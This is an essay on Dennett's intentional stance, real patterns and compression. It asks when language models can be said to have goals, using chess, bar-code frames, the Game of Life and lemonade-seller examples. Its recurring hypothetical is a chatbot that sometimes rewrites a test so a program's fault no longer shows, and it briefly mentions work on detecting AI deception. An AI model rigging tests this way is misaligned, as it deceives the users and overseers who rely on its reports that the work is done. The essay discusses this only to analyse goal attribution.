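# When does an AI system have goals? The intentional stance, real patterns and partly coherent models

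## What it means to predict a system by its goals

The intentional stance is a method of prediction. One treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it believes and what its goals are, and expects it to do whatever would serve those goals. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the method and drew from it a view of what beliefs and goals are: a system has them to the extent that the method works on it. ("Intentional" here is a philosopher's term for being about something, as a belief is about the thing believed. It does not mean "on purpose".)

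People often predict each other's behavior from goals without noticing. They now do the same with chatbots, though less reliably. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to repair a faulty program. In nine sessions out of ten, it keeps working until the program runs properly, but in the tenth it rewrites the test so that the fault no longer shows. The chatbot usually acts as if it wants working code, which raises the question of whether it does.

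### Three stances toward a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. A player taking what Dennett called the physical stance would predict the move by tracing the electrical effects of each input through the circuits to the reply at the printer. This would work in principle, but nobody would ever finish the calculation. In practice, people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine won't reply because it is unplugged.

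An opponent who has a copy of a chess program can take the design stance, which means ignoring the circuits and predicting moves by following the program's instructions, assuming that every part works. Anyone who predicts when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, is doing the same thing. These predictions fail when a part breaks. People also can't make them when a program is too complex, and Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

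The human opponent can still ask which move is best. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the program is good at pursuing the aims of chess and predicts the move a rational player would make with those aims and the same information. This prediction can fail if the program has a blind spot, if several moves are about equally good, or if the opponent is too weak a player to find the best one. Even so, it narrows the options a great deal. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) points out that a typical position offers many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering.

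That essay, which became a chapter of Dennett's 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, gives the method as a recipe:

1. Assume that the system is rational.
2. Assign it the beliefs it ought to have. For the most part these are the truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn; a false belief needs a special story.
3. Assign it the desires it ought to have. For a person these start with survival, food, comfort and the like, and extend to whatever the person believes will secure them.
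4. Work out what such an agent would do, and predict that.

The predictor attributes to the chess computer beliefs about the rules and the position of the pieces, and the goals of winning pieces and giving checkmate. If taking your knight would lead to losing a rook a few moves later, the predictor expects the computer to leave the knight alone. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate as the computer makes mistakes.

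A determined interpreter could use this recipe to make nearly any move look sensible. When a prediction fails, as Dennett observed, people first adjust the information or the weight of the goals they attribute to the agent, and only later doubt its rationality. Dennett conceded that attributions of belief and desire depend on each other in a circle, but held that some things outside the circle anchor them: a creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and natural selection's tendency to produce good designs. A chatbot has no obvious needs. Its training may stand in for natural selection to some degree, but attributions of belief and desire to it have to rest mainly on the regularities in its behaviour.

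### Is predictability enough?

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one that ascribing beliefs and desires helps to explain and predict. The definition did not imply that such a system really has them. By 1981 he held the stronger view that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer.

Philosophers call a thesis of this kind interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the system doesn't also need consciousness or a particular neuron for each belief, and no hidden inner state can make up for behaviour that doesn't fit the hypothesis. Dennett used the word "interpretationism" a little reluctantly, for a looser idea on which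 having a belief is like having style, and whether someone has it depends on what the observer cares about. He accepted only part of this idea, holding that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

The main rival is representationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders hold that believing something centrally involves having a representation with that content in one's mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), which argues for a competing view, calls representationalism probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy. Applied to goals, the view implies that the chatbot wants working code if some state inside it represents working code and steers its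 output in the right way. Dennett compared this to asking whether a person has a virus, because the answer depends on what is inside and behaviour is a symptom of it.

The two views give the same answer about most people most of the time. They give different answers about a system whose behaviour fits a goal closely while nothing inside it corresponds to that goal. Dennett expected some loose version of the inner-language hypothesis to prove true of brains, but he objected to treating it as obvious. Someone can accept that behaviour shows a pattern of beliefs and desires while doubting that a matching pattern in the brain produces that behaviour, because these are separate empirical claims.

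In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think language models are easier for representationalists to assess than for those who judge belief by behaviour. Researchers can inspect everything inside a model, whereas the behavioural evidence is thinner than it is for humans. But they also doubt that an inner representation counts as a belief if it does not guide behaviour consistently across prompts. The chatbot's tenth session is therefore a problem for both views.

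### The lectern that wants to stay put

Interpretationism can seem to attribute goals to absurdly many things. Dennett illustrated this objection with the lectern in a lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that, as a rational agent, it will stay put, and we would be right. If perfect prediction is enough for something to have goals, then the lectern has goals, and so does everything else.

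Dennett replied that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern gives us no predictive power we did not already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. Accuracy alone therefore counts for very little. A goal attribution should be judged by its predictive gain, which is how much better it predicts than a stated baseline, after a penalty for any extra complexity. For the lectern, the baseline might be the rule that furniture stays where people leave it, and the gain over that rule is zero.

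How well a goal explains a system's behavior depends a good deal on which other explanation it is compared with. Lederman and Mahowald compare a falling apple with a person buying coffee. Gravity explains the apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does. A complete physical account of the coffee drinker would be more accurate than "she wants coffee", but nobody could use it. So Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances it covers, and how easily one can derive predictions from it. They allow that the verdict may depend on the available alternatives.

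How easy a prediction is depends on who is making it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from particle physics. Treating people as having goals would not improve the Martians' predictions, so by this test people would seem to have no goals. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, and still not see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

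This seems right about stockbrokers, but the argument now depends on whether the patterns are real rather than on prediction. Dennett later tried to define real patterns in terms of compression. The argument also doesn't settle which baseline is fair for a chatbot. Random choice is easy to beat, but a mechanical rule such as "repeat whatever the prompt suggests" may be much harder.

### Putting a number on the payoff

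Comparing a goal attribution with a baseline requires probabilistic forecasts and a way to score them. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who gave the event a probability of one half scores −1, and one who gave it a quarter scores −2. Confident forecasts that turn out wrong score very low. On average, no forecaster scores higher than one who states the true probabilities.

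In a chess position with 30 legal moves, six of them good, a baseline that assumes random choice gives each move a probability of 1/30 and scores −4.9 bits whatever the machine plays. A forecast based on the intentional stance might give each good move 15% and spread the remaining 10% over the other 24. It scores −2.7 bits when the machine plays a good move, a gain of 2.2 over the baseline, and −7.9 when it plays a bad one, a loss of 3. If the machine finds a good move nine times in ten, the forecast gains an average of about 1.65 bits a move. A machine that moves at random plays a good move only one time in five, so attributing a chess player's goal to it makes the forecast about 2 bits a move worse than the baseline.

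Unlike the goal in chess, a chatbot's goals aren't known in advance. The usual way to write down a guess about them is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent choosing coherently picks the outcome with the higher number. Suppose a working program gets 10, an honest admission of failure 4, and a rigged test 0. Under uncertainty, the agent weights each number by its probability, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5, and a coherent agent would take it over a certain 4.

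Such numbers exist only if the agent's preferences are transitive. If it prefers the working program to the admission, and the admission to the rigged test, it must also prefer the working program to the rigged test. If it chose the rigged test over the working program, the working program's number would have to be both higher and lower than the rigged test's.

Transitivity also makes a utility function useful for prediction, because two observed choices can imply a third that the agent hasn't yet faced. Testing an attribution on behaviour that wasn't used to fit it is called held-out prediction, and it is the best protection against the lectern trick. For example, ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so an experimenter can fit the utilities to 30 of the choices and predict the other 15. An interpreter who invents a new motive for each choice can explain the first 30 perfectly but can't predict the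 rest.

The same arithmetic shows how much a goal helps prediction when the chatbot only usually acts on it. If the chatbot picks the working program over the rigged test nine times in ten, the best possible forecast beats a coin toss by an average of 0.53 bits per choice, compared with one bit if it always does. At six times in ten, the advantage is only 0.03 bits. By this measure, having the goal is a matter of degree, and the degree drops steeply as the choices get less reliable.

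### How a language model can fail to be coherent

Today's chatbots run on language models, and some of their inconsistency comes from how these models work. Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model is good at predicting the next word of existing text. Further training on rated answers makes it a better conversational assistant. After that the weights normally stay fixed, but the context changes. The context consists of the request, the conversation so far, any instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and any files the chatbot has opened. Given a context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. One run of the weights on a particular text is an instance, and a popular chatbot has many instances running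 at once.

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices and statements fit one set of beliefs and goals. The mildest departure from it is variation between runs. Even with identical weights and context, random sampling can produce a different early word, which leads the system to repair the code in one session and rig the test in another. A probabilistic forecast can allow for this. The variation makes the attributed beliefs and goals less useful for prediction, but not contradictory, much as a person with a weak preference for tea sometimes orders coffee.

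Variation between contexts is more troubling when the contexts differ only in wording, or in something else irrelevant to the choice. Some variation is rational, since new information ought to change what an agent does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance often helpful with language models but sometimes much harder to apply than with humans or animals, because a change of context easily changes a model's beliefs, and because models readily take the description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

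Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and sketch two possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that the instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another instance is writing. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the outputs. If the first proposal is right, the model as a whole has no single set of goals. The second risks the same problem as the lectern, where attributing a goal doesn't help predict anything, unless someone can say in advance what would please the user.

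A model's stated beliefs can also conflict with its choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns an event a 60% probability and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet pays two dollars for every dollar staked, accepting it would gain 80 cents per dollar on average, so either the 60% doesn't guide the model's choices or the model is pursuing something other than money. Smolin and Wilder point out that humans constantly show the same kind of mismatch. Dennett partly explained the human case by arguing that language forces people to state desires more exactly than they have them, as when a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. A stated goal may therefore describe the real one inaccurately, in which case the mismatch is more reason to doubt the statement than to doubt the goal.

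Interpretationism sets no fixed limit on how irrational a system can be and still have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that someone called Lu is a professor of French history. The model then says, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing that belief to the model is still useful, because it predicts that the model will also say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. If the model gave very inconsistent answers to further questions about Lu, the attribution would at some point stop being useful for prediction. If its answers were like this on every subject, Lederman and Mahowald say, an interpretationist would conclude that the model has no beliefs at all.

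## Dennett's noisy bar codes: when a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say how much disorder a pattern can contain and still be real. He began with printed dots and then applied the result to beliefs and desires. Most philosophers at the time assumed that beliefs either exist, like viruses, or don't, like banshees. Dennett wanted to defend a position in between, and hoped a simple, uncontroversial case would make that position look less evasive.

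### Six frames of dots

Dennett used a program to print six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row the program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. He called this pattern bar code. The program also switched some dots at random to the wrong colour: 1% of them in frame D, 10% in B, 25% in A and C, 33% in E and 50% in F. The bars in D are nearly perfect. F looks like static, and nobody could tell from the print that the same program made it.

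Someone who knows about the program may want to say that F also contains a hidden bar code. Dennett thought that a pattern nobody could discern even in principle was close to a contradiction. To make "in principle" precise, he asked how many bits it would take to send each frame to someone else. The crudest method is the bit map, which reports every dot in turn and takes 900 bits for any frame. D can be sent in a much shorter message: ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. By this criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when nothing much shorter than the series will reproduce it.

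A plain list of exceptions is a poor way to send most of these frames. Dennett gave no bit totals, but they are easy to work out. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing the nine or so exceptions in D takes about 90. Listing the ninety or so in B takes nearly as many bits as the bit map, and listing those in A would take more than 2,000.

A better code records whether each dot is flipped instead of naming the positions of the flipped dots. If each dot flips independently with probability *p*, the shortest code uses an average of log₂(1/*p*) bits for a flipped dot and log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) for an unflipped one. At 25% noise, that is 2 bits for each of the 225 flipped dots and 0.415 for each of the other 675, or about 730 bits in all. The receiver also needs to know the length of the rows, the width of the bars, the starting colour and the noise rate. The 40 bits included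 for this in the table are a guess, but a few small numbers shouldn't take much more.

| Frame | Noise | Bits for the flipped and unflipped dots | Total with the pattern | Saving over the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 113 | 787 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 462 | 438 |
| A, C | 25% | 730 | 770 | 130 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 863 | 37 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 940 | −40 |

The saving shrinks steadily as the noise rises. It is small in E, and in F the bar-code description is slightly longer than the bit map, because it includes a statement of the pattern, which doesn't shorten the rest of the description.

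These are the same bits as in the logarithmic score. A forecaster who expects a bar code with 10% noise gains 0.53 bits per dot over a coin toss, the same gain as for the chatbot's nine-in-ten choices. The saving for a whole frame is that gain summed over 900 dots, minus the bits needed to state the pattern. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) also puts the criterion in probabilistic form, treating a real pattern as a conditional distribution that gives a compressed description of the frame.

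The amount of data also matters. If describing the pattern takes 40 bits, the bar code description stops saving bits on a 900-dot frame at about 38% noise. At 45% noise, it would use extra bits on that frame but save more than 600 on a frame a hundred times larger. A weak tendency can therefore be a real pattern in a long record but not in a short one. At exactly 50% noise, the description saves no bits, however large the frame is.

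Dennett pointed out that sending a frame's name, such as the letter F, instead of its dots only works if the receiver already has the frames on file. A system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long, as long as the frames themselves. The same reasoning counts against an interpreter who invents a new motive for every action, since the message has to include each new motive.

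Showing that there is *no* pattern is much harder. Gładziejewski (2025) notes in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that there is no general way to compute the length of the shortest possible description. For example, computers usually produce "random" numbers with a short subroutine, so anyone who had that subroutine and its starting value could probably reproduce F exactly in fewer than 900 bits. Strictly speaking, F probably contains a real pattern, though it isn't bar code and no viewer could use it. Likewise, a successful goal attribution is good evidence of a pattern in a system's behaviour, but a failed one is mostly evidence that this particular goal doesn't help.

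### A chess player made of cells

Dennett used the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Horton Conway, to connect his dot patterns to minds. It consists of a grid of square cells, each on or off, and one rule that determines each cell's next state. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies the rule patiently can predict the state of every cell with certainty.

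Some configurations can also be described as objects. Five cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which reappears after four steps one square further along a diagonal. Another configuration, an eater, can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Strictly speaking, nothing moves, because cells only switch on and off. But "the eater will destroy that glider" is quick to predict and usually correct, though it can fail if debris from elsewhere arrives first.

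An engineer could in principle use such parts to build a computer that runs any program. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen 3 kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across. Dennett imagined a configuration like this playing chess against itself. A viewer with no idea what it was would see a haze. One who guessed that it was a computer could ignore the cells and follow the program. One who guessed that it was playing chess could ignore the program as well, work out White's best move, and translate it back into the stream of gliders that stands for "rook takes queen". That would take a minute or so of thought, whereas working it out from the cells would mean updating trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps.

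This saving differs from the one in the bar codes, which was a saving in bits. The rule and the starting grid already fix every cell of the entire chess game, so someone who has them needs no extra bits to describe the rest. Treating the configuration as a chess player saves computation by leaving out nearly all the detail. The resulting predictions may be wrong, because the chess program may play badly. Dennett moved from one kind of saving to the other without much comment, which led to some of the later trouble with the criterion.

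### What the Martians miss

Nozick's Martians, who predict all human movement from physics, are like someone who runs the rule of the Game of Life on an infinitely fast computer. They gain nothing from saving computation. If attributing goals did nothing else, it would be only a convenience for predictors with limited computing power.

In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what will happen next. The phone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and they hear her ask whether the caller is coming home early with the boss, then tell him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate, among many other things, how the car will brake to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away that the Earthling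 knows nothing about.

The Earthling's advantage in this example is more than speed. What happens in the kitchen determines almost nothing about the positions of particles five miles away, so a Martian who observed only the phone call couldn't use physics to predict the car's arrival, however much computing power it had. The Earthling could still predict it by attributing a plan. Only a Martian who already had a complete physical description of everything relevant would gain nothing from attributing a plan, and no real predictor has such a description.

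Even that Martian might be missing something, as with the stockbroker's order. If the Martian reran the afternoon with slightly different starting positions, the car would take different paths but the wine would nearly always arrive, and a single perfect prediction doesn't reveal this. *Everett and Structure*, a paper on the philosophy of quantum mechanics, makes a similar point about high-level theories in general, and adds that the low-level explanation is full of irrelevant detail. Dennett also noticed that the story has a flaw that helps his case, because a Martian who bets against an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as someone with beliefs and a wish to win.

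### Two people betting on the same data

Dennett imagined two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones sees a bar code with the noise of frame E and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones counts as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that fails only about 5% of the time. Brown thinks Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that it can't be an illusion, because betting on it makes money.

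Gładziejewski's way of counting favors Brown in this argument, at least in bits. It adds the length of the model to the length of the corrections the model needs. For the string 0110111001101110, Gładziejewski compares a model that repeats 01, at 2 bits plus 10 errors, with one that repeats 01101111, at 8 bits plus 2 errors. Counting one bit per error, the shorter model totals 12 bits and the longer one 10, while copying out the string takes 16. The best pattern, which is easy to overlook even in sixteen digits, isn't among the candidates. It repeats 01101110, at 8 bits with no errors. On a 900-dot frame, Brown's corrections take 258 bits and Jones's take 823, so Brown comes out ahead unless the complicated pattern takes about 600 bits to state.

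But Jones valued the simple pattern because it is quick to use. Suppose both bet at even odds and stake the fraction of their money that makes it grow fastest. Brown's money then doubles about every 1.4 bets and Jones's about every 12. Jones's money still grows faster than Brown's if Brown's calculations take so long that Jones can place nine bets for each of Brown's. Gładziejewski separates the two issues in a way that seems right to careful readers of Dennett. On this account, which description is worth using depends on the observer's purposes and resources, but how far a description compresses the data does not depend on the observer.

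Jones and Brown can at least agree that Brown's pattern contains Jones's, but they have no such agreement when they interpret a person, Ella, by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their interpretations agree in outline and differ in places. Suppose they each make 100 yes-or-no predictions about her. On 70 they agree and are right, on 10 they agree and are wrong, and on the other 20 they disagree and each is right ten times. Both are right 80% of the time, far better than chance. If there is no pattern to who is right when they disagree, neither can use the results to improve, and Dennett held that no deeper fact then makes one interpretation the true one. This can hold even when they disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will take her own life. Whoever is wrong attributes the error to noise, as the other did on other occasions.

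Dennett still thought an interpreter could be wrong, as one is who has to explain away repeated failures with stories about bizarre beliefs. Each story also makes the description longer.

Dennett didn't discuss combining the two interpretations. A third forecaster could use both, with 87.5% confidence when they agree and even odds when they don't. Recording Ella's 100 choices would then take about 63 bits, compared with 72 using either interpretation alone. But the combined forecast doesn't describe someone with a single set of beliefs and desires, so an interpreter who insists on a single set has to accept a worse forecast.

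The chatbot from the previous section might be such a case. One interpreter says that it wants working code, another that it wants to pass whatever test it faces. Their predictions differ only when the chatbot has a chance to rig the test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that different attributions may even give identical predictions in all the situations we care about, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. An observer can assume that a dog wants food and work out what it believes about the unattended dinner, but usually has to guess a language model's desires and beliefs together.

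### From Fodor to Churchland

Dennett used the frames to arrange five philosophers by how real they took beliefs to be, with Fodor at one end. Fodor thought the pattern in people's behaviour is real only if a cleaner version of it exists in the brain, written in the inner language, just as a perfect bar code existed in the program before the noise was added.

But a bar code can arise without a perfect original. Dennett made another set of frames from five blurry stripes, in which black dots were denser around certain lines. A second process then repeatedly placed a small window on the frame at random and turned all the dots inside it to the majority colour. This produced fairly sharp edges, although the original stripes had none. He and the philosopher Paul Churchland suspected that language sharpens beliefs in a similar way, much as the waiter's question sharpens the desire for baked beans.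 *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues similarly that a linguistic theory of grammar can describe something real in brains and language models without matching a hard-coded circuit in either. It also notes that the comparison with the Game of Life is limited, because what underlies beliefs and desires is notoriously complex, unlike the game's simple rules.

Donald Davidson thought beliefs were real, and that rival interpretations of a person differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. Dennett called this analogy flawed, because Brown and Jones sometimes bet on different outcomes, while the two temperature scales never conflict. His own realism was therefore milder than Davidson's. Richard Rorty's was milder still, since he held that the pattern is only in the eyes of the people who see it. Dennett replied by contrasting folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining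 people by their beliefs and desires, with astrology. He said that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns to others, but never by betting on them.

Churchland, at the far end, admired the predictive power of folk psychology but denied that beliefs exist. He expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would drop folk psychology. Dennett granted that a detailed enough account of the brain would predict some of what now looks like noise, but he doubted that anyone would want to use it, since the more detail it included, the closer it would come to a bit map. He treated this as a bet about future science.

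### Does compression justify high-level models?

Chaitin's definition is about reproducing data exactly, but high-level models are lossy, meaning they permanently discard detail. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) that the practice of data science undermines the usual justification for real patterns, which treats high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour. Lossiness is a problem because leaving things out can shorten any description. "About half the dots are black" is a very short, true description of frame F, but it doesn't show that F contains a pattern.

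A simple remedy for the frames is to count the corrections needed to recover the exact image as part of each description's length. With corrections included, "bar code with 25% noise" is still shorter than the bit map, but "about half black" isn't. *Computational Mechanics*, a paper on the mathematics of patterns, is more favourable to inexact descriptions. It credits Dennett as apparently the first to make trading accuracy for simplicity central to an account of what patterns are, and describes emergent phenomena as patterns that allow a large drop in complexity for a small loss of accuracy.

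Whether the loss is small depends on what the data are. Calling a Game of Life configuration a chess player leaves out nearly everything about its cells but describes its moves well. At the 1.65 bits saved per move in the earlier example, the description saves 66 bits over forty moves, and over enough games the saving will exceed the bits needed to state the aims of chess. Interpretationists care about choices rather than particles, so treating the moves as the data seems the right reply for them to make. But someone then has to decide which glider streams count as which moves, and with a contrived enough translation, even a passing cloud could be read as playing chess.

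Under Millhouse's alternative criterion, as summarized in the Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns*, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. Millhouse measures this complexity by the length of the computer program that would carry out the interpretation. For a chess computer, the program needs only a short table matching printed symbols to moves. For the Game of Life configuration, the table is longer but stays the same from game to game. For the cloud, the program would have to list separately which arrangement of droplets counts as which move, and would be about as long as the record of the game. The summary's own example of a bogus pattern is a signal that researchers found when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, which correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives.

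This test works well for cases where the interpreter supplies most of the pattern. It doesn't seem to rule out a goal for the lectern, because "it wants to stay where it is" takes hardly any interpretation. A goal attribution needs a short translation and must also help predict behavior, and it can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

### If any pattern is real, are all of them?

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that no criterion can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Mathematically, any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder. Scientists often use this to find several patterns in the same data. In measurements of sea level, they find one pattern due to the Earth's rotation, another due to uneven gravity, and others due to tides and winds. Astronomers ignored the marks that ozone left in their records of starlight until one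 of them used those marks to study ozone in the twentieth century. Since something in the world causes every part of the data, McAllister concludes that every pattern is evidence of some structure, and that if any pattern is real, all are. On this view, any goal we attribute to a system would be as real as any other, provided we count enough of its behaviour as noise.

Dennett never answered this. He had planned to write a short response to each chapter of the book containing the essay, but died before he could, according to an interview in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

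McAllister objects to prediction as a test, arguing that a pattern that fails on new data is still present in them, only with more noise, and that any cut-off for noise is arbitrary. For black and white dots, though, matching only half the dots is a natural cut-off, because a random pattern does as well. If a random 900-dot pattern is laid over frame D, it will match about half the dots. The corrections then take 900 bits, and stating the pattern takes another 900. Together they reproduce the frame exactly, as McAllister says, but they use twice as many bits as the bit map. Nearly all possible ways of dividing data into pattern and noise are like this.

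McAllister's argument against compression is cleverer. It starts with data that a real pattern compresses best, then rearranges the other causes so that a bogus pattern compresses the data better and the criterion favours the wrong one. However, whoever rearranged the causes to make the bogus pattern fit has given it a cause, so it is hard to see why it still counts as bogus. Dennett's criterion doesn't reliably detect causes anyway, since the bar-code program made F and he was content to say that bar code isn't there. McAllister wants to know which patterns have causes in the world, while Dennett wanted to know which ones a predictor could use. Every output of a chatbot has causes, but most of the goals one could name would be useless for predicting it.

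Some patterns fit a small sample by luck. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) therefore treats compression as necessary but not sufficient, and also requires the regularity to persist across different sets of data from the same system. For goals, this means that an attributed goal must predict behavior that wasn't used to infer it.

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, also asks for independent evidence. Scientists accept that something exists when it shows up in independent kinds of measurement, as atoms did when very different methods gave the same count of them. The Game of Life is a misleading model by this standard, because a glider shows up only in the grid. An older definition by Ladyman and Don Ross was stricter in another way. McAllister reads it as allowing at most one real pattern in any set of data, which would force a choice between Jones and Brown for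 no obvious reason. The demand for independent evidence seems more useful. A goal that appears in a system's answers should also appear in its actions. This is hard to check for a chatbot that only talks, because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out, nearly everything it does is also something it says. Coding agents are easier to check because their actions can contradict their statements.

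## The lemonade seller who gives wrong change: attributing beliefs to the irrational

The noise in Dennett's bar codes was random, so a forecaster could allow for it but couldn't predict which dots would be wrong. People's mistakes are often more predictable. A tired cashier is more likely to get a hard sum wrong than an easy one, and anyone describing the mistake will mention what the cashier thought the total was. Dennett's method starts by assuming that the system is rational, so it isn't obvious how it can describe someone making a mistake.

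The American philosopher Stephen Stich pressed this point in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011). A neighbourhood boy sells Stich some lemonade and gives him two cents too little in change. Stich says people would naturally assume that the boy isn't yet very good at mental arithmetic. Rational beliefs and desires could also explain the wrong change, since the boy might think a quarter is worth only 23 cents or might want to keep the two cents, but nobody would think of these explanations first. Dennett had claimed that people doubt an agent's rationality only as a last resort. Stich thinks this is true only of mistakes we can't imagine making ourselves.

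An afternoon of sales would probably show which explanation is right. A boy who thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents will give two cents too little change to everyone who pays with one. A cheat will rarely give too much change. A boy who is bad at subtraction will sometimes give too much and sometimes too little, and will make more mistakes when the subtraction is harder. So "he's bad at subtraction" is a real alternative to the rational explanations, because it leads to different predictions.

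### If belief requires rationality

Stich's general argument takes Dennett's early definitions literally. An ideally rational agent never holds contradictory beliefs and believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If having beliefs requires this kind of rationality, we cannot say that an astronaut set the controls wrongly because they made a slip in a hand calculation or forgot to allow for an asteroid visible through the window. Desires raise the same problem. Someone who knows that chocolate gives them a week of painful hives may still want the chocolate bar at the checkout, and eat it.

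Blame also depends on which beliefs we attribute to people. Stich imagines Oscar, an engineer whose job is to halt dangerous operations at a factory. Before an explosion, Oscar had data that logically entailed an equation any competent safety engineer would have recognised as a sign of trouble. But the theorem needed to derive the equation was proved only six months after the accident. If Oscar believed everything his data entailed, he knew about the danger and did nothing. Otto, a more junior employee, had memorised the rule that a flashing red light means evacuate. He can't excuse himself by saying that he saw the light and remembered the rule but never thought to evacuate.

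Stich explains the difference by saying that we compare other people with ourselves, not with an ideal. Any of us could have missed Oscar's equation, but we can't imagine missing Otto's conclusion, so we look for a hidden motive. On this account, to say that someone believes it is raining is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would make us sincerely say "It is raining." The similarity depends partly on what else the person would conclude.

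*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes experiments that make it harder to dismiss the objection as a matter of occasional slips. The psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half covered, and asked which covers they had to remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The correct answer is the card with a circle showing on the left and the card with no circle showing on the right. Only 5 of 128 university students got this right. Most of the others chose the card with a circle showing on the left, either alone or together with the card with a circle showing on the right.

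Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assumes near-perfect logic does worse than one who treats every selection as equally likely. Four cards allow 16 possible selections, so the equal-odds forecaster scores −4 bits per student. One who is 95% sure that each student will answer correctly, and spreads the other 5% evenly, scores about −7.9. A forecaster who bets mainly on the two common mistakes should beat both, while still treating the students as largely sensible, in that they understand the instructions, want the right answer, and will defend the one they gave.

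Assuming that everyone is less rational wouldn't work either, because how well people reason depends partly on what they are reasoning about. When the experimenters used envelopes and the rule "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it", 22 of 24 people chose correctly, although the logic was the same.

### Dennett's reply

Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, returned to the lemonade seller and gave specific amounts. The lemonade costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back a dime and a penny. If the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, perhaps blush, and hand over two more cents. We expect this because we think he believed the change was right, doesn't want to cheat anyone, and can see that 25 minus 12 is 13 once he thinks about it. So even when we say he made a mistake, we assume he has other beliefs and desires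 that are fairly rational. Dennett argued that these can't make complete sense of the mistake itself. To explain that, we have to leave the intentional stance and look at how the boy does subtraction.

Dennett also relaxed his account of what rationality requires. He took Oscar's case to show that a rational agent need not believe everything its beliefs entail, and he declined to equate rationality with perfect consistency. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore nevertheless read him as keeping the entailment requirement as an idealisation.

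The reply answers the charge that the intentional stance has nothing to offer once someone errs, but it is less convincing about the slip itself. A parent can predict that a child will have more trouble with 32 minus 17 than with 25 minus 12 without knowing how the child's brain carries out subtraction. The prediction is about what the child will come to believe. Dennett had earlier called such generalisations loose, and said that rigorous support would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance. That may be so, but they already predict better than the assumption of perfect arithmetic does, and better prediction was the reason for attributing beliefs in the first place.

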